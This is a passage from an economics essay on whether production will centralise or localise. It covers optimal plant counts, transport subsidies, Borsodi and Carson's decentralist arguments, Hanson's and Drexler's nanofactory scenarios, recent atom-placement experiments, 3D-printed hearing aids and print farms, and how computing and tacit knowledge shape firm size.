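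The total cost also changes very little near its lowest point. It is only about 4% higher with twice or half the model's ideal number of plants, and 42% higher with ten times that number. An industry could therefore have considerably more or fewer plants than the ideal at little extra cost, so habit, rivalry and politics can also influence the number.

The model omits a good deal:

- It ignores the cost of labour and of bringing in materials, which may favour a site near a mine or a port.
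- Real customers live in clusters, and a plant in a big city can be both large and close to them.
- Freight has economies of scale of its own, since a large plant can fill whole trains.
- Delay, spoilage and learning by experience don't appear at all.
- For phones or chips, the formula could recommend less than one plant, and there the penalty for adding plants is steeper. Going from one plant to two could add up to 26% to plant costs and save almost nothing on freight.

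### Political reasons for local plants

Four of the factors that Hanson listed are political: fear of relying on foreigners, fear of secession, regulation and subsidies.

Fear of depending on foreign suppliers now strongly influences industrial policy, particularly in the United States. But a plant can move to a new country without getting smaller. In March 2025, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced that it would raise its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, enough for six chip factories. That month, Hyundai opened a car plant in Georgia and planned to expand its capacity from 300,000 vehicles a year to 500,000. The main evidence comes from individual projects like these, because counts of "reshoring" usually cover jobs and investment, not plant size. These projects are the largest and most publicised, and smaller plants might follow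 a different pattern.

There are also economic reasons to expect large plants. Vernon argues that high American wages, especially for skilled staff, favour products that a company can make in large numbers for years without changing the design. The United States makes nearly all it needs of most basic materials, such as steel and plastics, in enormous plants, but it does much worse at small batches. Most products assembled there contain imported parts that are cheap to ship, so a product assembled near the buyer may still contain parts made far away. Vernon opposes most active industrial policy and may underrate what it can do, but the argument about wages doesn't depend on that view.

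Shipping data from just before the latest wave of projects don't suggest that production was moving closer to customers. Between 2017 and 2022, the tonnage that American businesses sent less than 50 miles fell by 5%, while the tonnage they sent 1,500 miles or more rose by 55%, though those long trips made up only 2% of the total. The data measure distance from an American factory or warehouse, so they don't capture any change in how far imports travelled to get there.

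Subsidies probably favour big plants. The US government, for example, awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for its Arizona factories. A politician can take credit for a single site with thousands of jobs much more easily than for five hundred workshops, and a large company can afford to hire people to negotiate.

Hanson's point about regulation is weaker. A small plant may escape an inspector's notice, but if it has to comply, it spreads the cost over fewer products. Carson argues that licensing, zoning and health and safety codes protect larger businesses by preventing households from selling what they make on any significant scale. The LessWrong contributor likewise expected licence fees and regulations to keep nanofabrication plants out of people's garages, though every small city would have one or two. A plant close to its customers may also have neighbours who object to it. Syverson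 describes a concrete plant that had become surrounded by housing. By 1958 its manager was paying for dust control so that the homeowners would not force a rezoning.

Centralised production may make secession more economically damaging without preventing it. In the Soviet Union, a single plant often made most of the country's supply of a product, so each republic depended on factories in the others. The republics left anyway in 1991, and many of their factories lost suppliers and customers.

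### The case for small producers

Some decentralists think that small plants are already cheaper and that governments and accounting habits hide this. In the 1920s Ralph Borsodi, an American advocate of self-sufficient homesteads, doubted that it was worth the trouble for his wife to can their own tomatoes. He added up the costs, including electricity and the market value of their labour, and found that the home-canned tomatoes cost 20–30% less than those in the shops. After experimenting with weaving, sewing and furniture-making, he concluded that a family could make more than two-thirds of what it bought more cheaply at home.

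Borsodi accepted that a factory could usually make the same item for less. But he called factory costs "only first costs", because the buyer also pays for transport, warehouses, wholesalers, retailers and advertising. He argued that an electric motor gives a household most of the benefit of machinery, and that beyond that point a bigger factory saves little on production while its distribution costs rise steeply. Carson calls this Borsodi's law. In terms of the 1996 debate, T includes far more than freight, so home production can cost less overall even when H is well above C.

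The argument is convincing for tomatoes, which are heavy, perishable and easy to process. The Borsodis also grew their own, so they had no main ingredient to ship. It is less convincing for other goods. Carson concedes that Borsodi learned new skills unusually quickly and may have left learning time out of the costs. Borsodi himself thought factories were better for making cars, motors, electrical appliances, wire and pipe. Since then, rising wages have made an hour of work at home more expensive, while factories have reduced the hours of work needed for each item.

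Carson himself proposes that neighbours with different skills trade with one another and share equipment that would otherwise stand idle, while small factories with general-purpose machines make what households can't. As evidence that small shops could have matched mass production, he cites Ford, where an assembly worker's "task cycle" fell from 514 minutes to 2.3 before the moving assembly line, which reduced it only to 1.19. Carson credits most of the gain to interchangeable parts, which a small shop could also have used. But a task cycle is the time before a worker repeats the same operations, so it falls when each person's job becomes narrower, even if a car takes just as many hours to build, and narrow jobs are practical only at high volume.

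The decentralists' other main argument, which Carson makes in FEE's *The Distorting Effects of Transportation Subsidies* (2010), is that governments subsidise long-distance transport. When general taxes pay for roads, a company with one distant plant passes part of its delivery costs on to the public, including competitors that sell only to their neighbours. C4SS's *Straining at Trains and Swallowing Highways* treats highways and suburban sprawl as a vast government project rather than mostly the result of individual preferences. The complaint also appears outside anarchist writing. An article in Fortune (2025) contrasts American railways, which spend over $23 billion a year on their own tracks, with trucking companies, which use 4 million miles of public road and pay fuel taxes that don't cover the damage their trucks cause.

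To pay their way, trucks would have to cover the costs they impose on others beyond the taxes they already pay. David Austin of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated these unpaid costs at about 20% of the cost of truck transport, compared with 11% for rail. In the CBO breakdown, road damage makes up about a fifth of the costs trucks impose before taxes are subtracted, and accidents, pollution and congestion make up most of the rest. According to another FEE article, net subsidies covered 12% of American road spending in 2004.

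In the model above, raising freight costs by 20% increases the best number of plants by about 24%, so an industry with 100 plants would have 124, each about a fifth smaller. Carson is right about the direction, but the effect is modest. Doubling the number of plants would take a 78% rise in freight costs. He could answer that today's subsidy is the wrong measure, because governments helped build the railways and highways before companies built factories to suit them. That is plausible, and a model of present costs can't rule it out. But private companies might have built similar networks and charged for them.

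Small plants have prospered without being close to their customers. Carson's favourite example is Emilia-Romagna in northern Italy, where networks of small firms use flexible machines and share out the work. Production there is decentralised in plant size and ownership, but the firms cluster together and sell well beyond the region. Such districts can also lose their independence. In Sheffield and Birmingham, small manufacturers increasingly supplied parts to large ones, bought equipment to suit a particular customer and gradually lost the ability to make anything else. They remained small and separately owned, but their biggest customers came to decide what they made. Carson blames this on an economy that governments had already tilted towards mass production.

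## Would machines that can make almost anything bring production home?

The small firms of Emilia-Romagna use flexible machines but still sell to distant customers, so flexibility alone does not make production local. Hanson separates flexibility from local production in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, where he works out what each of his five assumptions about nanotechnology would change.

### Four steps towards a factory at home

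| Scenario | What has to hold | What Hanson expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | New products, such as smaller and cheaper computers and sensors, and perhaps tiny medical implants |
| General plants | Savings on design, retooling and the plants themselves outweigh the extra time, energy and inputs that general plants use | More varied products that change faster, and workers with less specialised skills |
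| Local production | Small plants are very general and run almost without people, even when something breaks | Transport and labour costs mostly disappear, and hobbyists design products |
| Over-capacity | Plants are so fast and cheap that owners can leave them idle | Design, marketing and regulation account for most of the cost, as with software and music |

In a fifth scenario, plants copy themselves, which is one possible way to reach over-capacity. Hanson thought the mild scenarios more likely, but studied the radical ones because they would bring more change if they happened.

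Atomically precise manufacturing could stay in a handful of very expensive plants. General plants might move closer to customers, but how much closer depends on the range of goods they make. Hanson's "general" plant might make most consumer goods, most household furniture or just most kinds of mattress. A wider range lets a plant serve a smaller area, because a town that buys too few mattresses to keep a mattress factory busy may buy enough furniture for a furniture factory.

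Suppose, in the earlier model of plant and freight costs, that ten industries of equal size have 100 plants each, and that a general plant can make the goods of all ten at no extra cost for a given output. Total cost is then lowest with about 250 general plants instead of the original 1,000. Production becomes more local, because goods travel 37% less far on average, but also more centralised, because each plant makes four times as much.

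Hanson thought that plants able to run almost unattended in a home would be harder to design. But once they existed, he thought, amateurs could design products for them, just as they write programs for PCs.

Hanson also expected sellers to bundle designs together. Suppose one customer values a coat design at $80 and a chair design at $20, and another values them the other way round. A seller who charges $80 for each design earns $160, but selling the pair for $100 earns $200. He imagined households spending most of their income on "lifestyle packages" of designs for clothes, furniture, food and cars, then paying separately for materials and energy. A family could own its factory but still rent almost all the designs it used. Sellers would have to coordinate, though, and stop customers with different packages from sharing designs.

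### Why general-purpose computers won

Hanson models the general plant on the computer, which replaced most special-purpose signal processors even though those processors could produce the same results faster, with fewer transistors and less energy. Computers replaced them because manufacturers made so many computers that they became cheap, and because programming one for a new task was usually easier than designing and building a new device.

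For factories, as with the taillight-stamping machine, the answer depends on volume. Let F be the cost of designing the process and setting up for a product, and v the cost of each unit after that. A specialised plant usually has a higher F and a lower v. The general plant is cheaper for any production run shorter than:

break-even run = (F for specialised − F for general) ÷ (v for general − v for specialised)

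Suppose a mould costs $20,000 and then makes parts for $1 each, while a printer needs $100 of preparation and makes them for $5 each. The printer is cheaper for up to about 5,000 parts. If everyone wants the same part, the mould is much cheaper.

The analogy with computers is weaker here because a general-purpose factory may waste machine time, energy and materials on every unit. General-purpose computers waste transistors and time, but both became so cheap that the waste rarely mattered. Energy and materials have not fallen in price nearly as fast as transistors. Even in computing, specialised chips returned for graphics and AI, where there is enough similar work to repay the cost of designing them. General-purpose factories should therefore do best with products that people want in small numbers or many versions, and worst with standard products made in large numbers, such as screws and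 bottles.

### The case for the home nanofactory

Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a proposed system that might fit on a desktop and turn natural gas, propane or acetylene into products of diamond-like material. It would also need electricity and cooling. Drexler argues from physics that if tiny devices can position reactive molecules precisely and work fast enough in parallel, they should be able to build large objects from common materials. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler (2013) argued that this would let people make far more of what they want at lower cost.

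Drexler's targets are ambitious. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the field in the mid-2010s, lists several from his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a system of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). He told Open Philanthropy that his proposal did not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, which makes it more modest than the machine Clemmensen had defended in 1996.

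*Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) gives the most detailed account of what a household would pay. Freitas assumed a 10-kilogram appliance that costs about $4,400, makes one kilogram of goods an hour, and runs half the time for ten years. Over its life it would make about 44,000 kilograms, so the machine would add 10 cents to the cost of each kilogram. Feedstock would add 70 cents, and taxes, licences, financing and similar costs 20 cents, for a total of about $1. At the time, bread and meat cost $3–5 a kilogram, good shoes about $100 and a good laptop about $1,000. Freitas expected the average price of durable goods to fall perhaps a hundredfold over twenty years, and the price of food and other nondurables to fall perhaps fivefold.

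Leaving this machine idle would cost very little. Freitas estimates that four people use 1,600 kilograms of nondurables a year. If they made only those, the machine would cost them just 28 cents a kilogram. This is what Hanson meant by over-capacity.

The feedstock price is less certain. Acetylene, which many theoretical designs use, sold for about $18 a kilogram, largely because the law requires special tanks to transport it safely. At that price, home-made food would cost more than food from a shop, though home-made shoes would still be a bargain.

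Design costs are a bigger gap in Freitas's estimate. He considers a royalty of 10 cents a kilogram, which is the typical 10% applied to a product that already costs $1 a kilogram, though he says licensing could push some items well above $1. But a laptop takes as much work to design whether a factory or a household makes it, and its designers would have to recover that cost. His $1 figure is best understood as the cost of making one more copy, and Hanson expected design, marketing and regulation to cost much more than that.

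Even a nanofactory that worked as cheaply as Freitas assumed might not belong in the home. The comparison from 1996 still applies, because a company could put the same machines in a central plant. By Freitas's own figures, propane cost about 31 cents a kilogram wholesale and 90 cents delivered to a house, so the central plant would save 59 cents on every kilogram of gas. Trucking a kilogram of goods 500 miles costs about 11 cents at the 20 cents per ton-mile used earlier. The home machine would be cheaper only if the last stretch of delivery to the customer's door cost more than the remaining 48 cents a kilogram. It could easily cost that much for a single parcel, but might not for a weekly load of groceries.

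Freitas's household would not be self-sufficient either. It would get its gas through a utility connection, and he assumed that the machine could not make weapons or another nanofactory. He left out machines that use air or waste as raw material because he expected governments to regulate or ban them.

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson later accepted much of Drexler's view of the distant future. He agreed that mature nanotechnology would probably shorten supply chains, reduce long-distance trade in goods and allow factories not much bigger than their products. This was a large concession for Hanson, who had written "Whither Manufacturing?", although a small factory can still stand in a shared building. He objected to Drexler's timing. He guessed that the field had come 10–30% of the way since 1986 without noticeably speeding up, and so had one to three centuries to go.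 A commenter replied that this assumed human minds would do the work, and that machine intelligence could make progress much faster.

### What laboratories can build now

When Open Philanthropy reviewed the field, there was no scientific consensus that Drexler's kind of manufacturing was possible even in principle. A US National Academy of Sciences report had found no specific technical flaw in his calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of such systems. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 later demonstrated some of the basic operations.

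The most relevant work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface, and researchers often don't know exactly how the atoms at the tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a method that avoids this problem. A flat silicon chip is mounted where the tip would normally be, and specially designed molecules on the opposite surface act as the tips. The same molecules can image the chip and add or remove atoms on it.

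In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites. They worked at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's surface, which left a reactive spot. They then removed the protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, lined the molecule up with the spot, and brought the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond formed. When they pulled the surfaces apart, the carbon pair stayed on the chip.

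They placed nine pairs in an X, 18 atoms in all. They also attached new pairs to existing ones to form four-carbon chains, which is progress towards building upwards from the surface. The four steps of one sequence succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of attempts. If the steps are independent, about 70% of sequences would finish without an error. With a 97% success rate at each step, only about 5% of hundred-step sequences would finish without an error.

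A useful object needs far more steps. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Even if every device placed a pair of atoms per operation and worked at Drexler's target of a million operations a second, finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 2.5 quadrillion devices working at once. The Ottawa team places one pair at a time and takes a new image after each small approach.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that results depend heavily on the tool. On bare silicon, the same kind of molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then made a tool with carbon in place of the germanium atom and with shorter legs. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at a less extreme 77 kelvin. They used it to make structures by removing about ten atoms in sequence. So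 a general-purpose nanofactory may need many specialised tools, as a machine shop does.

Other groups are working on speed and automation. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Sun's *中国原子级制造* ("Atomic-scale manufacturing in China", 2026) reports that Nanjing University and its partners have a facility that can generate over a thousand new kinds of artificial molecule in five minutes. Song Fengqi, the physicist who described the facility, thought there might be a wave of industrial development in atomic-scale manufacturing within ten years. But making many kinds of molecule quickly is different from putting each one in its place in a large object, and nobody has yet built even a small nanofactory.

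Some companies are pursuing general plants at a larger scale. Atomic Machines' *The Matter Compiler* advertises a single plant that turns digital designs into many kinds of microscopic machine, whereas the existing industry, according to the company, needed a separate process for each device. This is a vendor's description, and its chart of possible products shows one device of its own, PrimeSwitch, among many that remain open. But the company plans a flexible factory that ships to customers, and does not suggest that each customer should have one.

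### Hearing aids: a custom product from distant plants

3D printing already offers a way to test these ideas, and Hanson described his general-plant scenario as a mature form of 3D printing. Many forecasters expected printing to make production local. In *Emerging Tech 2015*, a World Economic Forum article, Meyerson (2015) described a system that would replace much of the material supply chain with digital information and make products very close to the customer, but he added that complex goods would still need traditional factories. In 2017 the bank ING forecast that printing could eliminate as much as 40% of world trade by 2040.

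Hearing aids are a good test because almost the whole industry switched to printing the shells in under 500 days in the mid-2000s. Each shell has to fit one person's ear, so there is little to gain from making identical copies. Printing cut production from nine steps to three: scanning, modelling and printing.

Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2019), in *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?*, studied what happened to trade. They used United Nations records from 1995 to 2016 for 117 countries and 330 products, all of them high-tech goods or instruments such as optical and medical equipment. Their first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in hearing-aid exports after 2007 with the change in exports of similar products:

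log of exports = country-product effect + country-year effect + β × (hearing aids from 2007 on) + error

The country-product effect accounts for lasting differences, such as one country's long-standing strength in hearing aids. The country-year effect accounts for anything that affects all of a country's exports in a given year, such as a recession. β then measures the extra growth in hearing-aid exports. The researchers' preferred comparison, with other high-tech instruments, gave a β of 0.456. Since e^0.456 is about 1.58, exports were about 58% higher than expected. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 115%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

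The second method was to build a "synthetic control" for each of 33 countries that had exported hearing aids throughout the period. This is a weighted mix of the country's other high-tech instrument exports, chosen to match its hearing-aid exports before the switch. By 2016, actual hearing-aid exports were about 56% above the synthetic control. The team then repeated the exercise 5,000 times with randomly chosen products that had not switched to printing. About 12% of the trials produced a gap at least as large, so this result alone is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

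The "roughly 60%" in the 2019 version comes from these two estimates. In the journal version, *Is 3D printing a threat to global trade?*, Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2022) also used differences in when producers adopted printing. This better separates the effect of printing from that of other events around 2007, and it raised the estimate to about 80%. They again found no sign that production had moved closer to users.

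The likely explanation is that printing made hearing aids better and cheaper, so people bought more of them. The average price of a hearing aid imported into the United States fell by about 25% after 2007. Among Americans over 70 with hearing loss, the share who used one rose from about 26% in 2008 to 32% in 2013. A falling price can increase trade even if some production moves closer to customers, but here Denmark, Switzerland and Singapore remained the main export centres. China, Mexico and Vietnam gained market share, and the top three exporters' share of world exports fell from 65% to 52%. Production therefore spread to more exporting countries without moving to where the patients were.

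Part of the reason is that hearing aids are light and cheap to ship. There are also economies of scale in the equipment and skills needed alongside the printer. Freund and colleagues put the printer's price at about $150,000, which they thought too low to explain why six companies held about 99% of the market. But producers also need scanners, modelling software and technicians who can fit the electronics into each shell, a skill that printing left largely unchanged. One firm can still run several plants. Starkey, an American manufacturer, prints 98% of its hearing aids in facilities around the world, according to Taylor and Downing (2021), in *Listen*.

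The study is less informative about a machine that makes whole products, because printers make only the shell of a hearing aid, while the electronics come from specialised plants. Even if every clinic printed its own shells, the electronics would still cross borders. Dental crowns are simpler, but they also seem to cross borders. The British company Renishaw prints metal crowns and bridges from scans of patients' teeth, in runs of eight to ten hours, and sends them to dental laboratories elsewhere in Europe. The laboratories add porcelain and ship them to dentists, who don't need a printer even though each crown is unique.

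Freund and colleagues also looked at 35 other groups of products that manufacturers had begun to print, or soon could. After 2007, exports of these products grew about 6% more than exports of comparable goods. This evidence is much weaker, because the groups mix printable and unprintable products and the researchers had to assume that printing reached all of them in the same year. Countries that had specialised in these goods lost exports, which may mean production was moving from places with cheap labour to places with more capital.

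The changes in trade varied with product weight, as the earlier evidence on freight would suggest. The printable products ranged from spectacles at 52 grams to machine tools at 98 kilograms. Exports of light products grew most. Imports of heavy ones, mainly machinery, fell, as they would if more were being produced locally. Freund and colleagues warn that weight may also affect which products manufacturers choose to print.

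UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade*, a press release about the journal article, adds that the increase in trade could be short-lived. Production of some goods could become more local if printers become more accessible to local producers or even consumers. The hearing-aid results can't rule this out, because they come from an industry that uses expensive printers and skilled staff.

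### Small factories and emergency production

Several companies have tried to build small, flexible factories near their customers. Adidas, which makes most of its shoes in Asia, opened highly automated "Speedfactories" in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta. It hoped to get new designs to local shoppers within days or weeks. In November 2019 it announced that it would close both within months and use their technology at suppliers in Asia. Adidas evidently still wanted the flexible methods but no longer thought it needed to use them near its shoppers. The suppliers already had workers, materials and other factories nearby.

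Local Motors, an American company, planned to build vehicles in small "microfactories". In 2014 it printed the body of a car at a Chicago trade show in about two days, but the motor and much of the running gear came from Renault. Most of what makes a car hard to build still came from a conventional supply chain. The company closed in January 2022.

The British company Arrival planned to build electric vans in microfactories that would cost about $50 million each and make 10,000 vans a year. Plastic composite panels would remove the need for giant metal presses and paint shops, two of the main reasons car plants are large. Arrival's British business went into administration in February 2024 without having reached volume production. Because the company ran out of money before either its new van or its new production method was ready, its failure is weak evidence about what a working microfactory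 would cost to run. Small plants would still have to cover the fixed cost of designing a van, and many of them would have to share it before the price could come down.

Emergencies change the calculation because the distant factory may be unable to deliver at any price. In March 2020 a small engineering company in northern Italy printed replacement valves for breathing equipment when a local hospital could not get them from its usual supplier. Taylor and Downing note that during the pandemic people in many countries used 3D printers to make protective equipment and medical device parts closer to those who needed them. In the break-even formula, moulding was cheaper per part, but the moulded parts would have arrived too late.

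Flexibility made this possible, since a printer that had been making toys could start on face shields the same day. Being close to the hospital also helped, because engineers could test a part and correct it within hours. But neither advantage lasts once ordinary suppliers recover and manufacturers have had time to make moulds for the new products. The pandemic is a good reason to keep printers available as a reserve, but it is weak evidence of where people would choose to make the same goods in a normal year.

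### One printer at home, or hundreds under one roof?

Desktop printers are now cheap enough for many households, so the price of the machine is no longer the main obstacle. Suppose a household prints for 100 hours a year and a business for 6,000, and both keep their machines for five years. The cost of the printer for each hour of printing would be:

| Price of printer | At home | In a business |
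|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1.00 | 2 cents |
| $5,000 | $10 | 17 cents |
| $150,000 | $300 | $5 |

Heavy use would wear out a cheap printer sooner, which would narrow the gap in the first row. A three-hour print at home on the $500 machine has a machine cost of about $3, which can be less than the postage on a parcel. Hanson's over-capacity condition is already close to true for small plastic objects, but it is far from true for the $150,000 printers in the hearing-aid study.

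How soon a home printer pays for itself depends mostly on how many useful things its owner prints. A $400 printer that makes items worth $12 from $2 of plastic pays for itself in about nine months if the owner prints one item a week, but takes more than three years at one a month. That doesn't count the owner's time. If each item takes an hour of finding a design, adjusting the settings and dealing with failed prints, and the owner values that hour at more than $10, the printer never pays for itself. Hobbyists may enjoy the hour, so home printing can make sense for some people even if it isn't a cheaper way to supply everyone else.

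Economies of scale in printing depend on the process. Some industrial printers spread a thin layer of powder across the whole build chamber and fuse the parts that belong to the product. Spreading the powder takes about as long for one part as for a full chamber. If spreading takes eight hours and fusing takes six minutes a part, one part takes just over eight hours, while a hundred take 18 hours, or about 11 minutes each. A household can't fill the chamber the way a business with many orders can.

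An ordinary desktop printer, which melts a plastic filament, has much less of this advantage. It takes nearly ten times as long to make ten items as to make one. To make more at once, a business has to buy more printers, so equipment cost rises almost in proportion to output. By the logic behind the two-thirds law, businesses should have little reason to gather these machines in one place.

Although households can use desktop printers, businesses that sell printed toys, ornaments and spare parts run "farms" of hundreds or even thousands of them in a single building. Prusa Research, a Czech printer manufacturer, has long used hundreds of its own printers in Prague to make parts for new ones. A farm can change products as easily as a household can, by sending the printers a different file, so something other than the printer itself must explain why businesses group them together.

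Much of a print farm's advantage over a household probably comes from saving labour. Suppose a new design takes an hour to test and adjust, and each finished copy takes five minutes to remove, check and pack. A household that wants one copy spends 65 minutes on it, while a farm that sells 1,000 copies spends an average of just over five minutes on each. The farm also learns which settings cause failures, buys plastic in bulk and can move a job to another printer when one breaks down. These advantages are largest for popular designs. A household is still better placed to make a one-off bracket for its kitchen, because the farm would have to spend the same hour testing and adjusting the design and then post the bracket.

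The result would change if printers could do the testing and adjusting automatically. The household's labour would fall from 65 minutes to perhaps five, about the same as the farm's. The cost of posting a small parcel could then outweigh whatever the farm still saved on plastic and machines. That is why Hanson made nearly complete automation a condition for local production, and cheap desktop printers are not yet that automated.

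## Do information technology and AI favour large organisations or small ones?

Print farms do well largely because one worker's knowledge of a design can serve a thousand customers. Computers and AI make knowledge easier to store, copy and send, so they could change which organisations benefit from it. Computing itself has also moved from central machines to local ones and then partway back.

### Shared computers, personal computers and the cloud

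The forecasters of the 1970s were right that processing was cheaper on huge shared computers, but they left out the time and effort that sharing took. A user typically needed an account, a budget and someone's approval, and then had to wait for a turn. Suppose an hour of processing cost $5 on a shared machine and $15 on a personal one, but each job on the shared machine also took half an hour of paperwork and waiting. For a user whose time was worth $30 an hour, a one-hour job would cost $20 on the shared machine, compared with $15 on the personal one.

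In 2008, Hanson noted in passing that computing was becoming less local again. Amazon had begun renting out storage and processing over the internet in 2006, a service now known as cloud computing. Owning machines was often more trouble than sharing them, because a company with its own servers had to house, repair and protect them, while a cloud customer could rent a server in minutes. Sharing also keeps machines busy. A company that needs 100 servers for one week a year and ten for the rest would use only about 12% of their capacity if it owned them all. A cloud provider can rent the spare ninety to other customers.

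AI has strengthened the case for big shared machines. To produce each word or so of an answer, a chatbot's chips must read the billions of numbers that make up the model, and one reading can serve many users at once. A household running its own copy would need a full reading just for itself. Powder printers have the same advantage when they fill a chamber with parts instead of making one. People can run smaller models on a laptop, and some prefer this for privacy, but most chatbot questions go to a data centre.

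The personal computer is therefore poor evidence that production becomes local as technology improves. Computing moved towards users when sharing machines was inconvenient, then away from them once sharing became easy. The cloud is also poor evidence that factories will centralise, because delivering an answer from a distant data centre costs almost nothing, while a distant furniture factory still has to ship the sofa. In terms of the 1996 debate, T is close to zero for computing, so even a small saving in a central plant is enough to make central production cheaper overall. The history of computing is better evidence that control can be concentrated even when the machines are spread out, since billions of people carry a computer but a few companies run most of the services they use on it.

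### Why firms exist and what limits them

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist at all if markets work well. A car maker could hire a different welder for every weld. Coase answered that using a market has costs, such as finding suppliers, learning prices and negotiating contracts. An employer avoids many of these costs by hiring people and telling them what to do. But management costs money too, and managers make more mistakes as they take on more. A firm should therefore grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market.

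If a furniture maker can buy a chair leg for $4 plus $1 of ordering and checking, or make one for $4 plus 80 cents of management, it should make its own. Software that halves the cost of ordering and checking would make buying cheaper than making, while software that halves the cost of management would strengthen the case for making. Coase recognised that one invention could lower both costs. He thought the telephone would make firms larger if it mainly helped managers organise distant work, and smaller if it helped buyers and sellers more. Economists now disagree about AI's effect on firm size for much the same reason.

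Friedrich Hayek described another limit on central management in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that nobody could collect the knowledge a planning board would need, because much of it concerns particular places and moments. He was answering economists such as Oskar Lange, who thought such a board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts Hayek's examples, which include spare room on a half-empty journey and surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Markets let people act on such knowledge without reporting it to anyone. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and a factory on the other side of the world uses less without needing to know why.

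Large companies have the same problem as Lange's planning board, on a smaller scale. A head office with a hundred plants can set each plant's output, but the people in the plants know which machine is about to fail and which supplier is unreliable.

### Know-how that nobody can write down

Tacit knowledge is hard to collect because the people who have it can't put it into words. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Wang compares it to cooking, where a beginner won't make a great dish even with a well-equipped kitchen and a detailed recipe. In chip-making, tacit knowledge includes how to store the silicon wafers, how to enter a clean room and how much current to use at each stage. Any company with enough money can buy the machines, but Wang expects an inexperienced one to make a mess even with detailed instructions.

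In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Hanson remarks that producers often don't know how they achieve their quality. This happens because engineers adjust hundreds of settings over the years and keep the changes that seem to help, without finding out which ones matter. Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy dealt with this by requiring each new chip plant to match the original in every detail that might affect the result. The policy let Intel spread production over several sites without fully understanding its own process. But each site was a huge plant, because copying everything is too expensive for a small one.

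Wang argues that this know-how disappears when factories close, and admires the caretakers of Japan's Ise Grand Shrine, who tear down and rebuild the wooden shrine every twenty years so that the next generation learns how. Wang also attributes America's weakness in industrial robots to the departure of its manufacturers, since engineers who never see a production line will struggle to automate one. This is plausible, but Wang doesn't separate the loss of know-how from other causes, such as wages and exchange rates.

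Tacit knowledge gives large plants an advantage because they can spread the salaries of the experts who hold it over more units. A full-time expert who earns $150,000 a year adds 15 cents to the cost of each unit in a plant that makes a million units a year, and $15 in a plant that makes 10,000. Small firms can partly avoid this cost by clustering, as in Emilia-Romagna, where skilled people can work for several firms or move between them. A small plant far from any cluster has to do without the expert or pay the full $15 per unit.

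### Selling parts instead of recipes

Suppose a chemist discovers a coating that makes cutting tools last twice as long, and can sell either the recipe or the coating. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that knowledge is awkward to sell, because buyers can't judge what a recipe is worth until they have read it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. The chemist could ask for a royalty on each tool, but would have to check how many tools the buyer makes, and any employee who leaves could take the recipe with them. Selling the coating is easier, because customers can test a sample without learning how to make it, and they have to buy more when they run out.

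Patents only partly solve this problem. A patent owner can publish the recipe and still sue imitators, but an imitator may change an ingredient, or use the process inside a factory where the owner will never see it. In 1994, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed the research laboratories of American manufacturers and found that firms in most industries relied more on secrecy and on getting to market first than on patents. This supports Hanson's view that formal protection is usually weak.

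Where intellectual property is weakly protected, the owner of a secret keeps the sensitive step in a few plants and lets other firms do the rest, as Coca-Cola does with its concentrate. A producer that relies on tacit knowledge has even less choice about keeping that step in-house, because it has no complete recipe to sell. Where protection is stronger, companies sell designs. The British company Arm, for example, licenses processor designs to firms around the world and has traditionally left the manufacturing to others. Stronger patents could spread production across more plants, even though they give their owners a monopoly on the design.

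Home factories would make recipes harder to protect, because a design file for a household machine is a complete recipe and millions of customers would have a copy. A company that couldn't stop customers from sharing the file might design the product around one component that the household machine can't make, and sell that component instead.

### How computers moved decisions

Economists often treat a firm as a hierarchy for solving problems, in which people handle familiar problems themselves and pass unusual ones up. In this model, decisions move down the hierarchy when information gets cheaper and up when communication does. Suppose a plant meets 80 unusual problems a month, and a planning system that costs $3,000 a month would let its manager solve them without help. If each call to headquarters costs $50 in time and delay, the calls cost $4,000 a month, so the plant should buy the system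 and decide for itself. If a company network cuts the cost of a call to $20, the calls cost only $1,600 a month, and headquarters should keep making the decisions.

Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). They found that plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which manages stock, orders and production in one system. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with internal data networks.

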